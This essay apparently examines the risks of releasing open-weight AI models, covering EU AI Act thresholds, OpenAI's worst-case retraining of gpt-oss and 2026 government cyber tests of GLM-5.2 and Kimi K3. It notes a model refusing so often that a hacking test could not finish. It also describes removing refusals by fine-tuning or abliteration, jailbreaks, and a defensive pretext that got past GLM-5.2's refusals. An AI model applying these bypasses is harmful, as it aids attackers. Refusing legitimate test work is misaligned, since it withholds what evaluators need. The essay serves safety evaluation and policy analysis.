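Very few companies will cross the threshold of a third of the original training computation. For the imagined model, that is 4 × 10^24 operations, which would take 64 NVIDIA H100 chips about two years at full speed and cost $3.3 million in rent, assuming $3 per chip per hour. Retraining the model to stop refusing harmful requests, using 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, would take about 3 × 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of the threshold. The same chips could in theory do this in under a minute, though real training is slower.

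The threshold therefore measures how much work someone has put into a model, which is a poor guide to how dangerous that work has made it. The Commission could argue that removing the safeguards changes the systemic risk significantly, however little computation it takes. But it has told developers in its FAQ that they become providers only if they use more than a third of the original computation, and a company that relied on this would have a good defence. The Commission also had sensible reasons to set the threshold high. For example, a small firm that adapts a model to Danish tax law should not have to do a full assessment of catastrophic risks.

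The guidelines justify the threshold partly on the ground that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. This suggests that the developer can foresee the effects of smaller ones. If so, it should include them in its own assessment before release, especially the removal of refusals, which is highly foreseeable.

Someone who keeps the model on a home computer for personal use is neither a provider nor a deployer, so the order would not require them to do anything. They might hear about the recall and delete the files. A professional user is a deployer with some duties under the Act, but the Commission still could not send that user an Article 93 order.

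### Why the duties before release matter more

After three months, a recall order would still do some good. It would end the developer's European service and remove the official download page, and many businesses would drop a model that the Commission had publicly called dangerous. But it would not keep the model from the people most likely to attack a hospital, who would already have a copy or could get one from a site outside Europe.

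The same order would be much more effective before a model is published, when the developer has the only copy. A developer should estimate its training computation before the main training run starts, and if it expects to exceed 10^25 operations, it must notify the Commission within two weeks. The Commission's AI Office could then know about a model months before anyone can download it. The office also encourages developers to cooperate informally during training.

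However, the Act does not require the developer to wait for permission to publish. The decision to publish rests mainly on the developer's own evaluation, which the European Commission might examine only after the release. The prospect of a fine gives a developer a reason to test properly, especially if it has customers in Europe. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that outside evaluation of models was still developing and that evaluators' methods might be inconsistent at first.

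The Commission gained the power to impose fines and request recalls a year after the duties took effect. By early December 2026 it had held these powers for only four months, so there has been little time to see how it will use them against open-weight developers. It has promised to work in stages and begin with cooperation, so the first cases may start as private discussions. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to make models released before August 2, 2025 comply, which covers DeepSeek's R1 and the early Llama models. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 came out later, so they don't get this extra time. If either has systemic risk, its developer should have evaluated and reduced that risk before publishing the weights.

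## OpenAI's test of gpt-oss as a misuser might alter it, August 2025

Under the EU's AI Act, the decision to publish a model's weights rests mainly on the developer's own evaluation. OpenAI faced that decision in the summer of 2025 with gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, and later described its reasoning in unusual detail. Before the release, its researchers altered the larger model as a misuser might. They retrained it to stop refusing harmful requests, gave it extra training in biology or hacking, and measured what the altered versions could do. This kind of test, called a worst-case evaluation, assumes that a capable misuser has already modified the model, so the result does not depend on access control.

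### Why refusal rates mislead

Google and Meta had estimated the possible harm from earlier open-weight models, including Gemma and Llama 3, by reporting how often the finished model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that these refusal rates describe only the version the developer released, while a determined attacker will retrain it. They work at OpenAI and were assessing the company's own release.

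One test consists of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, on which human experts score roughly 20%. The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release scored zero because it refused to answer. After retraining, the same model scored above the experts. The first score reflected only the model's refusals and greatly understated the knowledge already in its weights.

A release based on that score would also have been irreversible, as OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges.

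### The imagined misuser and the comparison models

The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. They assumed this attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further. To simulate the attack, they used OpenAI's most effective training methods, which few outsiders could match at the time.

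OpenAI's researchers made one version of gpt-oss that complied with harmful requests. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and its general ability stayed about the same. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. OpenAI also tracks whether models can speed up AI research, but the researchers made no hostile version for that. They judged gpt-oss far from dangerous in this area and thought a little more training would not change that.

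OpenAI measured the results against a threshold it calls "High" capability. A model reaches this threshold in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT agent, one of its hosted products, as High in biology. It could use filters and monitoring to guard against misuse of that product, but it would not have those protections for gpt-oss once the weights were released.

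The researchers also compared the hostile versions with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below High. The other comparisons were with DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking, open-weight models that anyone could already download.

### What the altered versions could do

The hostile biology version usually scored below o3 and close to the best open-weight models:

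| Biology test | Expert score | Hostile gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference |
| Hard-to-find practical knowledge (multiple choice) | 80% | Below | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
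| Finding errors in unpublished procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above |

On the practical-knowledge test, the model card instead puts o3 ahead, by 1.2 points according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The two documents cover slightly different versions of gpt-oss, and the difference could be due to chance. The choice of expert score matters more, because it can determine whether the same result counts as above or below expert level. The 80% in the table is what the experts' most common answers would have scored. Individual experts did worse. Their 80th percentile was 63%, which every model beat.

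OpenAI also paid SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, to run its own tests. On average, the hostile version did about as well as o3 on four of them, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser. OpenAI reports that SecureBio nevertheless found the hostile version less reliable and less thorough than o3 overall.

The hacking version improved much less. The researchers tested it on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text. It scored three points below o3 on the professional-level challenges, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also built five simulated computer networks for the models to attack, four easy and one of medium difficulty, and no model completed any of them unaided.

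Removing refusals could not make gpt-oss better at the hacking tests, because it had never refused them. It failed because it managed time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues call these failures of general ability, which a short course of hacking exercises was unlikely to fix. By the same reasoning, a later model that is better at long tasks should also be better at hacking, even if its developer never trains it to hack.

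### The outside reviewers and the decision to release

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its methods: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They read unpublished details of the training data and an early draft of the paper, and questioned its authors for an hour. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they considered most urgent. For example, it added training data on laboratory errors and a test that models could not have seen before.

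METR could recommend only improvements that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and its review did not consider whether OpenAI should release the weights (METR, 2025). METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its public account of the review. OpenAI asked METR to remove one reference to an unpublished draft, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

METR's main remaining concern was the threshold for rating a model High. It had asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it weighs test results together with other evidence. It later said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them. The lack of published criteria matters because o3, which outperformed gpt-oss, was itself close to the threshold. By METR's count, o3 had beaten experts on three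 of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. One reviewer suggested dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that no other test gave the same information. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot check the conclusion that OpenAI drew from the scores.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, concluded that even the hostile versions were below the High level in both biology and hacking. The company published the weights on August 5, 2025, under the Apache 2.0 licence. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions with the refusals removed have appeared since, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests. OpenAI's study had real gaps, but it did examine the kind of model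 that misusers would have.

### Measuring the safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define the safety gap as a subtraction:

safety gap = dangerous capability without safeguards − dangerous capability with safeguards

A direct measurement would need realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, which would be hazardous to publish. Dombrowski and colleagues, who work at FAR.AI, use a substitute. They measure how often a model answers harmless questions on related subjects correctly, and separately how often it complies with harmful requests. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of its dangerous capability. The following numbers are invented to show the calculation:

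| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of related questions answered correctly | 50% | 80% |
| Share of harmful requests answered, as shipped | 4% | 4% |
| Share of harmful requests answered, safeguards removed | 90% | 90% |
| Dangerous capability as shipped | 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 | 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032 |
| Dangerous capability, safeguards removed | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
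| Safety gap | 0.43 | 0.688 |

As shipped, the two models look almost equally safe. Once someone removes the safeguards, the large one is far more dangerous.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from 0.5 to 405 billion weights. Among the Llama models, accuracy on biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest to 85% for the largest. As shipped, most of them complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, although one model with 70 billion weights complied more often. Without safeguards, they complied with up to 95%, while their accuracy hardly changed. The safety gap therefore widened with size, as it did in the Qwen family.

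The estimate could be too high, because a model that does well on harmless multiple-choice questions may do worse on a dangerous task with many steps. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that two model families are too few to establish a general rule. The estimate could also be too low, because they only removed the models' refusals, whereas OpenAI also taught gpt-oss new skills.

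The safety gap measures how much a test of the shipped version would miss, so a model with a small gap can still be unsafe. A powerful model that never refused anything would have no gap, because it would have no safeguards to remove. For a decision about publishing weights, the size of the gap matters less than what the model can do without safeguards and what capability a misuser could add.

These results are now out of date. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 appeared in 2024, and o3 and gpt-oss in 2025. Much stronger open-weight models have followed, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which government institutes tested in the summer of 2026. By then, the best open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones at hacking, which would place them well ahead of o3. A developer today could repeat OpenAI's method but could not use its scores to justify a release. Wallace and colleagues expected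 that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued.

### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would give people much more help with biological weapons than the models they could already download. It concluded that the release might add a little but would not significantly advance what was available. This is an argument from marginal risk, and NTIA had also based its 2024 advice on marginal risk.

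The argument is especially strong for open weights. If people can already download three models as capable as a new one, nobody can recall those three. Withholding the new model would then leave a misuser with the same options as before, while researchers and defenders would lose a useful tool. The argument is weaker for hosted models, because a competitor might fix or withdraw its model the following week.

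Marginal risk is also easier to measure than total risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) notes that catastrophes are rare and depend on many circumstances, so nobody can put a reliable figure on a model's total risk. Giving two models the same test is much easier. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also favours this approach where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, provided that developers count the added harm in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks, for example, means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

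OpenAI retrained gpt-oss for harm but not the other open-weight models in its comparison, so it probably underestimated what misusers could already get from them and overstated the risk that gpt-oss added. But the comparison was also too generous to gpt-oss, because models with equal test scores can pose different risks. The 120b model runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip, while Kimi K2, with about a trillion weights, needs many. More people can afford to use a model that matches its rivals but costs much less to run. Williams and colleagues add that some misusers may not know which model is the most dangerous and may use the one from the best-known company.

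### When each release becomes the next baseline

The main objection is that the baseline rises with each release. If a score of 60 on some test would be unacceptable and the best open-weight model scores 40, each developer could publish a model only three points better than the best one available and describe the difference as small. The seventh release would score 61, which is over the limit, even though every developer had passed its own test.

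*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that this can happen when developers compare new models with existing ones instead of with a world before modern AI. Many writers call it the "boiling frog" problem. The post *marginal risk is bs* says a developer can pass any such test by advancing at the same speed in smaller steps, and that ten companies each adding 1% a month would together add 10%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) singles out open-weight releases and calls judging each one against the last a "slippery slope".

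The open-weight models available for comparison improved during OpenAI's study. At first, the researchers mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found the hostile version of gpt-oss somewhat better. Then Alibaba and Moonshot AI released Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI added them to the comparison and found that they had caught up, which supported its conclusion that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the capabilities of downloadable models. If OpenAI had finished a few weeks earlier, the same model would have looked like a bigger advance.

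Measurement error makes small increases harder to notice. Some of OpenAI's tests had margins of error several points wide. If a test cannot reliably detect a difference of three points, five releases that each add three points could raise the score by 15 while each looks no better than the one before.

Open-weight releases can also weaken the safeguards on hosted models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks compare their models' risks, explicitly or implicitly, with those of competitors' models. Microsoft's framework, for example, takes account of "currently available open-weights models". A developer that publishes weights because its model adds little risk may therefore give a company that hosts its own model a reason to relax its filters.

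Defenders of marginal risk can answer that developers can combine it with a fixed limit. OpenAI also required gpt-oss to stay below its High threshold, and Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of small releases could reach dangerous levels without any clear jump. A fixed limit solves the problem in the example above because the seventh model would exceed it. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommended setting a stable limit before measuring marginal risk.

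However, OpenAI's limit is not entirely fixed. OpenAI has not published its criteria for High, and its safety framework lets it relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a High model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's, though this last condition would mean little for an open-weight model.

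A more optimistic reply is that society can adapt. If laboratories that make DNA screen their orders better and companies fix their software faster, a more capable model may add no more risk than a weaker one did. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that much of the protection against misuse already comes from such businesses, including security companies and sellers of dangerous materials. This is a good reason not to treat rising test scores as proof of rising danger. But better defences cost money and take time, and a developer that relies on them should be able to show that they exist, which it cannot do by comparing models' scores.

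People also disagree about who is responsible. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs* considered an extreme case in which any of three developers might build an AI that kills everyone. With the numbers the commenter chose, the chance of disaster was 86.4% with two developers and 89.28% with three, so the third added less than three percentage points. The post's author conceded that the original estimate had been too simple. For open weights, this suggests that the first developer to publish a dangerous ability adds most of the risk and later ones add little. But if the ability develops in many small steps, it may be impossible to say which release was the first.

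Marginal risk is a reasonable second test for a model that has passed a fixed one. It is a poor substitute for a fixed test, especially because a developer can publish a model a few months late but cannot take back one it published too early.

### What the test could not show

OpenAI tested gpt-oss with the methods and tools of mid-2025, but people can still download and modify the same weights today.

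The researchers' training data was small and covered some skills poorly. For example, it included many codebreaking exercises but no previously unknown flaws in real software. They also did not try restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, although they did not expect quick gains from doing so. Someone with better data or a newer technique could make the model more capable than OpenAI did, and tests with present techniques cannot set an upper limit on what future ones could achieve.

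A model's performance depends partly on the software around it, which lets it browse, run programs and keep track of its progress. OpenAI used fairly simple software and said the model's hacking scores were probably a lower bound. More attempts also help, and the researchers estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges if it could try each one 367 times. An attacker who did this against a live network would probably be noticed, but one searching for flaws in a private copy of software could try as many times as they could pay for.

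A misuser can split a task among several models, giving each the part it does best. They might ask a stronger hosted model only harmless-looking questions and leave the parts it would refuse to an open-weight model with its refusals removed. OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals as a rough upper limit on what someone could get by tricking hosted models, but it did not test gpt-oss in combination with them. The models available to combine with gpt-oss have improved since then, so the same weights may now be more useful to an attacker than when OpenAI released them.

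OpenAI assumed an attacker with millions of dollars, which covers most criminals but not a government. Its assumption that this attacker could not train a similar model from scratch is weaker than it seems, because training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on NVIDIA H100 chips, or about $6.3 million at an assumed $3 an hour. The main obstacles would therefore have been skill and data. METR notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider better-funded actors, including well-meaning ones. For example, a biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for its own research and publish the result. An attacker could then start from a version with far more biological knowledge than any OpenAI had tested.

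## Government tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, summer 2026: what they measured and left out

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, it retrained the model as someone trying to misuse it might. In July 2026, government institutes in the United States and Britain reported on two much stronger open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The institutes measured the models' hacking skills in some detail, but only in the versions the developers supplied. They also had no say in whether the companies published the weights.

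### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on June 16. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's model-testing body, completed its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on July 8 and released it on July 17. Researchers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers instead of using a service run by Z.ai or another company. Their results therefore describe what anyone with a copy would get, without the filters a host might add. The researchers stored each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, as Z.ai seems to do for its customers. To check their setup, they reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores.

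The researchers reached the American models through cloud services. When they measured capability, they used versions of these models with the system-level safeguards switched off, so that filters would not hide what a model could do. GLM-5.2 scored lowest of the four on both of the main hacking tests:

| Model | ExploitBench (building attacks on browser flaws) | CTF Archive Diamond (capture-the-flag challenges) |
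|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April and offered it only to selected defenders. The public could use the other two American models, with their filters on.

CAISI combined these results with older hacking tests to give each model a single cyber score. It used item response theory, a method from human exams, which assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

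chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On CAISI's published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points above it solves the task about 91% of the time. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

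### What an ExploitBench score means

*ExploitBench*, by Lee and Brumley (2026) of Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. Google has already fixed these flaws, and the model receives the fix along with a vulnerable copy of V8, so it doesn't have to discover the flaws. It is in a similar position to an attacker who studies a security update to attack people who haven't installed it yet. The work is still difficult, and Google offers a $10,000 bounty for the first complete attack on each flaw.

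Many earlier tests counted a crash as a success. Lee and Brumley argue that this misses the hardest part, which is turning a crash into control of the program. They award up to 16 points, which they call flags, for progress through five stages:

| Stage | What the model must do | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the flaw | Make V8 run the faulty code | 2 |
| Trigger it | Make the vulnerable version crash or misbehave where the fixed one does not | 3 |
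| Gain limited control | Read and change memory inside the area where V8 confines web programs | 4 |
| Break out | Find and change memory outside that area | 5 |
| Take over | Redirect the program, then run code of the attacker's choice | 2 |

A program checks each flag automatically, so a model cannot earn one by claiming success. To test whether an attack can read memory, for example, the program hides a random number in memory and checks whether the attack returns it.

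CAISI's score is the share of available flags that a model collects across all 41 flaws, so GLM-5.2's 21.4% does not mean that it successfully attacked Chrome a fifth of the time. If all 16 flags applied to every flaw, a model that triggered each flaw but never gained any control would score 31% (5 of 16). To judge how useful a model would be to an attacker, it helps to know how often the model reached the last stage as well as its overall score.

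### Why GLM-5.2 refused some requests and accepted others

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards, and two results seem to conflict. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, on which it could work for up to 300 messages.

CAISI wrote each of the 30 requests to state a malicious or unauthorised purpose. The requests covered tasks such as planning attacks, sabotage and getting past common defences. ExploitBench tasks state no such purpose. They give the model a flaw, a fix and some tools, which a security researcher would also have when doing the same work legitimately. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with attacks when the request is not openly malicious.

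The 30 requests were also single questions, while the ExploitBench tasks were long projects. GLM-5.2 may be less likely to refuse during long projects, whatever the user's stated purpose. CAISI could have distinguished between the two explanations by adding a malicious purpose to the same ten tasks.

For each model, CAISI also tried the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the 30 requests, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But simpler methods worked. By June 25, nine days after the release, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) had reported that users could get past GLM-5.2's refusals by saying they wanted to protect a company from a password-guessing attack.

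If Z.ai made GLM-5.2 refuse all exploit work, the model would also refuse defenders. Anthropic had the same problem with Fable 5, but could give trusted organisations a version with fewer restrictions. The developer of an open-weight model has to choose one set of refusals for everyone.

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, also tested GLM-5.2. The model refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

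Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told reporters that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". A somewhat weaker model that helps everyone may be more dangerous than a stronger one that refuses.

GLM-5.2 did better at resisting hijacking, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or document to make an AI agent work against its user. All 31 public attacks that CAISI tried failed. This resistance is more likely than refusals to remain after someone downloads the model, because it helps the person running the model, who has no reason to remove it.

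### Kimi K3, tested before its weights were public

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on July 16 and promised the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23, four days before that deadline. The two institutes again switched off the American models' system-level safeguards:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models, average |
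|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws on which the model ran its own code (of 41) | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Steps completed in a simulated network attack (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The exact averages and GLM-5.2's zero come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score is three points higher here than in CAISI's own assessment, and the institutes do not explain the difference. The American average is far above Mythos Preview's earlier 57.2%. The institutes used the most recent leading models, so part of the increase probably comes from progress since April.

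The simulated network, called The Last Ones, represents a company with about 20 computers in four connected groups. The model starts with access to the network and must complete a 32-step attack, which UK AISI and CAISI estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

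The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks. But the simulation is easier than a real attack because it has no defenders, it does not penalise the model for setting off alarms, and its designers deliberately built a route through it.

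One success in ten attempts is a rough measurement, with a 95% confidence interval from below 1% to about 45%. If the true rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tried 22 times would have a 90% chance of at least one success. AISI estimated that an attempt of this length costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi K3's cost may differ, but at that price 22 attempts would cost less than $1,900. An attacker targeting a single guarded company would probably be caught long before the twenty-second attempt, but one targeting many small companies would need only a few of them to be badly defended.

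### A lag of four to seven months

Earlier in July, before the Kimi K3 results, AISI estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. For each of two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, it looked for a closed model that had performed about as well and compared the release dates.

One comparison used 70 short tasks on specific skills, such as finding flaws and breaking codes, with five attempts per task for each model. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. In the simulated network, which tests whether a model can keep a long attack going, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out almost seven months earlier, in November 2025. In similar tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months.

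GLM-5.2 was further behind in the long attack than on the short tasks. This suggests that CAISI's single score for hacking ability leaves out something important. However, AISI considers the long-attack result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also could not tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked a particular hacking skill or could not manage such a long job. An attacker could help with either problem, for example by doing a difficult step and letting the model continue.

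The short tasks are also limited because only eight of the 70 are at the level of a person with ten or more years' experience, where the best closed models would have the most room to pull ahead. When AISI gave the models a larger token budget and used its full set of 96 tasks, it still matched them with the same closed models, so the estimate does not seem to depend on the exact selection of tasks.

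Epoch AI has since made a separate estimate. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag at the upper end of AISI's range, with Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model. Epoch's index of general ability showed a lag of only four months in early 2026, so open-weight models may be further behind at hacking than at most other tasks.

### Far behind, or only months behind

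*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests that alarm about open weights may exceed the threat, because Kimi K3 did not complete an attack on any of the 41 flaws. This is reasonable, since a criminal who wants to take over other people's browsers gets little from a model that can only crash them. Kimi K3 also got about halfway, on average, through a simulated network with no defenders.

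But most of the closed models that the public could use that spring had done no better than Kimi K3's zero. In May, Lee and Brumley published results for eight of them. Only GPT-5.5 ran its own code in V8, on one flaw, and only when it used OpenAI's own software for programming agents. Mythos Preview, which the public could not use, did so on 18 flaws. By July, the leading models averaged 20. Kimi K3 was far behind the best models because they had improved very quickly.

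AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, about three weeks after the Kimi K3 results. By late September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) had compared the new model's ability to build complete attacks with Mythos Preview's. The researchers work at Anthropic, a competitor, but if they are right, Kimi K3's score of zero was reassuring only briefly.

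Kimi K3 does well on general tests but poorly at building attacks, possibly because of gaps in its training data. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training the model on answers from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder points out that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so answers of that kind would have been missing from the training data. If so, the model may lack hacking training more than it lacks general ability, and someone with the weights could try to add that training. OpenAI gained little when it gave gpt-oss extra hacking training, but gpt-oss was a much weaker model. Neither institute reported trying such training with Kimi K3.

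The results on browser flaws were fairly reassuring for a decision about Kimi K3 alone, and the successful network attack was less so. The lag behind closed models is a better guide to what people will soon be able to download. But the lag is a relative measure, so it doesn't show how much harm a downloadable model can do. A small hospital with poor security is in danger once such a model can break into its network, however much better the best closed model is by then.

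### The versions nobody tested

CAISI left the model-level safeguards on for every model it tested. It did not retrain GLM-5.2 to stop refusing or test a copy that someone else had altered. It also did not use "abliteration", which finds the internal pattern associated with refusing and removes it from the model's weights.

CAISI switched off the closed models' filters, so it measured more than an ordinary customer could get from them. It measured less than a skilled user could get from GLM-5.2, because such a user can alter the model's weights. If the aim was to compare what misusers could do, the method overstated the danger of the closed models and understated that of GLM-5.2.

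GLM-5.2 accepted all ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI checked for refusals, so removing its refusals would probably have made little difference to its hacking score on ExploitBench. Extra training and better software around the model could have mattered more. AISI, which also did no special preparation, says its own tests probably underestimate open-weight models slightly.

The omission is more serious for biology. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones. CAISI recorded whether the model answered and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct. It therefore did not measure how much GLM-5.2 could help someone make a biological weapon, with its refusals in place or removed. One reason to measure this is that GLM-5.2 scored close to Mythos Preview (91.4% against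 92.9%) on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The Kimi K3 assessment covered only hacking.

CAISI calls its safeguard results a "lower bound" because they measure only how easily someone can misuse a model through prompts. Misusing GLM-5.2 is therefore at least as easy as the tests suggest, and could be much easier. A reader who sees that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious requests could easily conclude instead that it is hard to misuse.

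OpenAI showed in 2025 that a developer can test an altered version of its model before release. A government institute could run the same kind of test on downloaded weights without the developer's permission.

### Testing after release, or with limited access

CAISI completed its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the weights were released, and the public could read it 31 days after the release. If CAISI had found an alarming problem, Z.ai could by then have fixed it only in its own service and its next release.

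The Kimi K3 assessment came out before the weights, which was a clear improvement, but it was much narrower. UK AISI and CAISI say they ran only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model. Kimi K3's overall hacking score was based on ExploitBench alone, so it was less certain than the other models' scores. AISI had planned to give Kimi K3 the same tests as GLM-5.2 once the weights were public.

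Government testers therefore got full access to each model at the same time as everyone else. To test a model thoroughly before release, they would need the developer to give them the weights early, or at least a hosted version they could retrain. Moonshot promised to release its weights eleven days after launch, which would have left little time even with that access, since CAISI spent twice as long on GLM-5.2.

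### Who chose what to test

No American law required Z.ai or Moonshot to submit a model for testing, and the White House's voluntary testing framework does not cover open-weight models. The institutes chose these models themselves. AISI picked the two in its lag study because they seemed likely to be the best open-weight models at hacking. This is a sensible use of limited staff, but it leaves out models that are dangerous in other ways and the altered versions that other people publish.

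The developers published little to supplement the government tests. According to CAISI, Z.ai reported no results for GLM-5.2 on hacking, hijacking or safeguards. The Next Web reports that Z.ai also published no safety framework for the model, although it and Concordia AI have written a general one for open-weight models.

Open weights make it easier for others to fill the gaps in government testing. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests that Irregular, a private security firm, ran on its own computers. The model solved three technical tasks that required several steps and a change of approach when the first attempt failed. Irregular did not have to ask Z.ai for access or for an exemption from its filters, whereas SaferAI could not complete one of its tests on Claude Opus 4.7. This ease of outside testing is one of the best arguments for open weights, but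 it helps only after the release.

### No power to stop a release

On July 23, UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 had completed a simulated company break-in by itself and that its safeguards had not hindered it. Moonshot published the weights later that month. Neither institute could have delayed the release, because both can test models and publish their findings but cannot forbid a release.

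No other authority intervened. American export rules would not have stopped a Chinese company from publishing its own model, and the European Commission could not fine developers until August 2. The Chinese government could have stopped both releases but did not.

The tests were still useful as a warning. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare, and its July estimate gave companies that read it a reason to fix known flaws quickly. But most organisations could do little with four days' notice of Kimi K3's abilities.

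This evidence also probably did not justify stopping Kimi K3's release, since the model failed on all 41 browser flaws. But nobody had said in advance what evidence would have been enough. OpenAI had at least required gpt-oss to stay below its "High" threshold, though it did not publish the criteria. The institutes published scores for Kimi K3 without a pass mark. Moonshot could still have posted the weights on schedule if the model had completed the simulated break-in nine times out of ten.

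## What two developers changed before release: GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, autumn 2026

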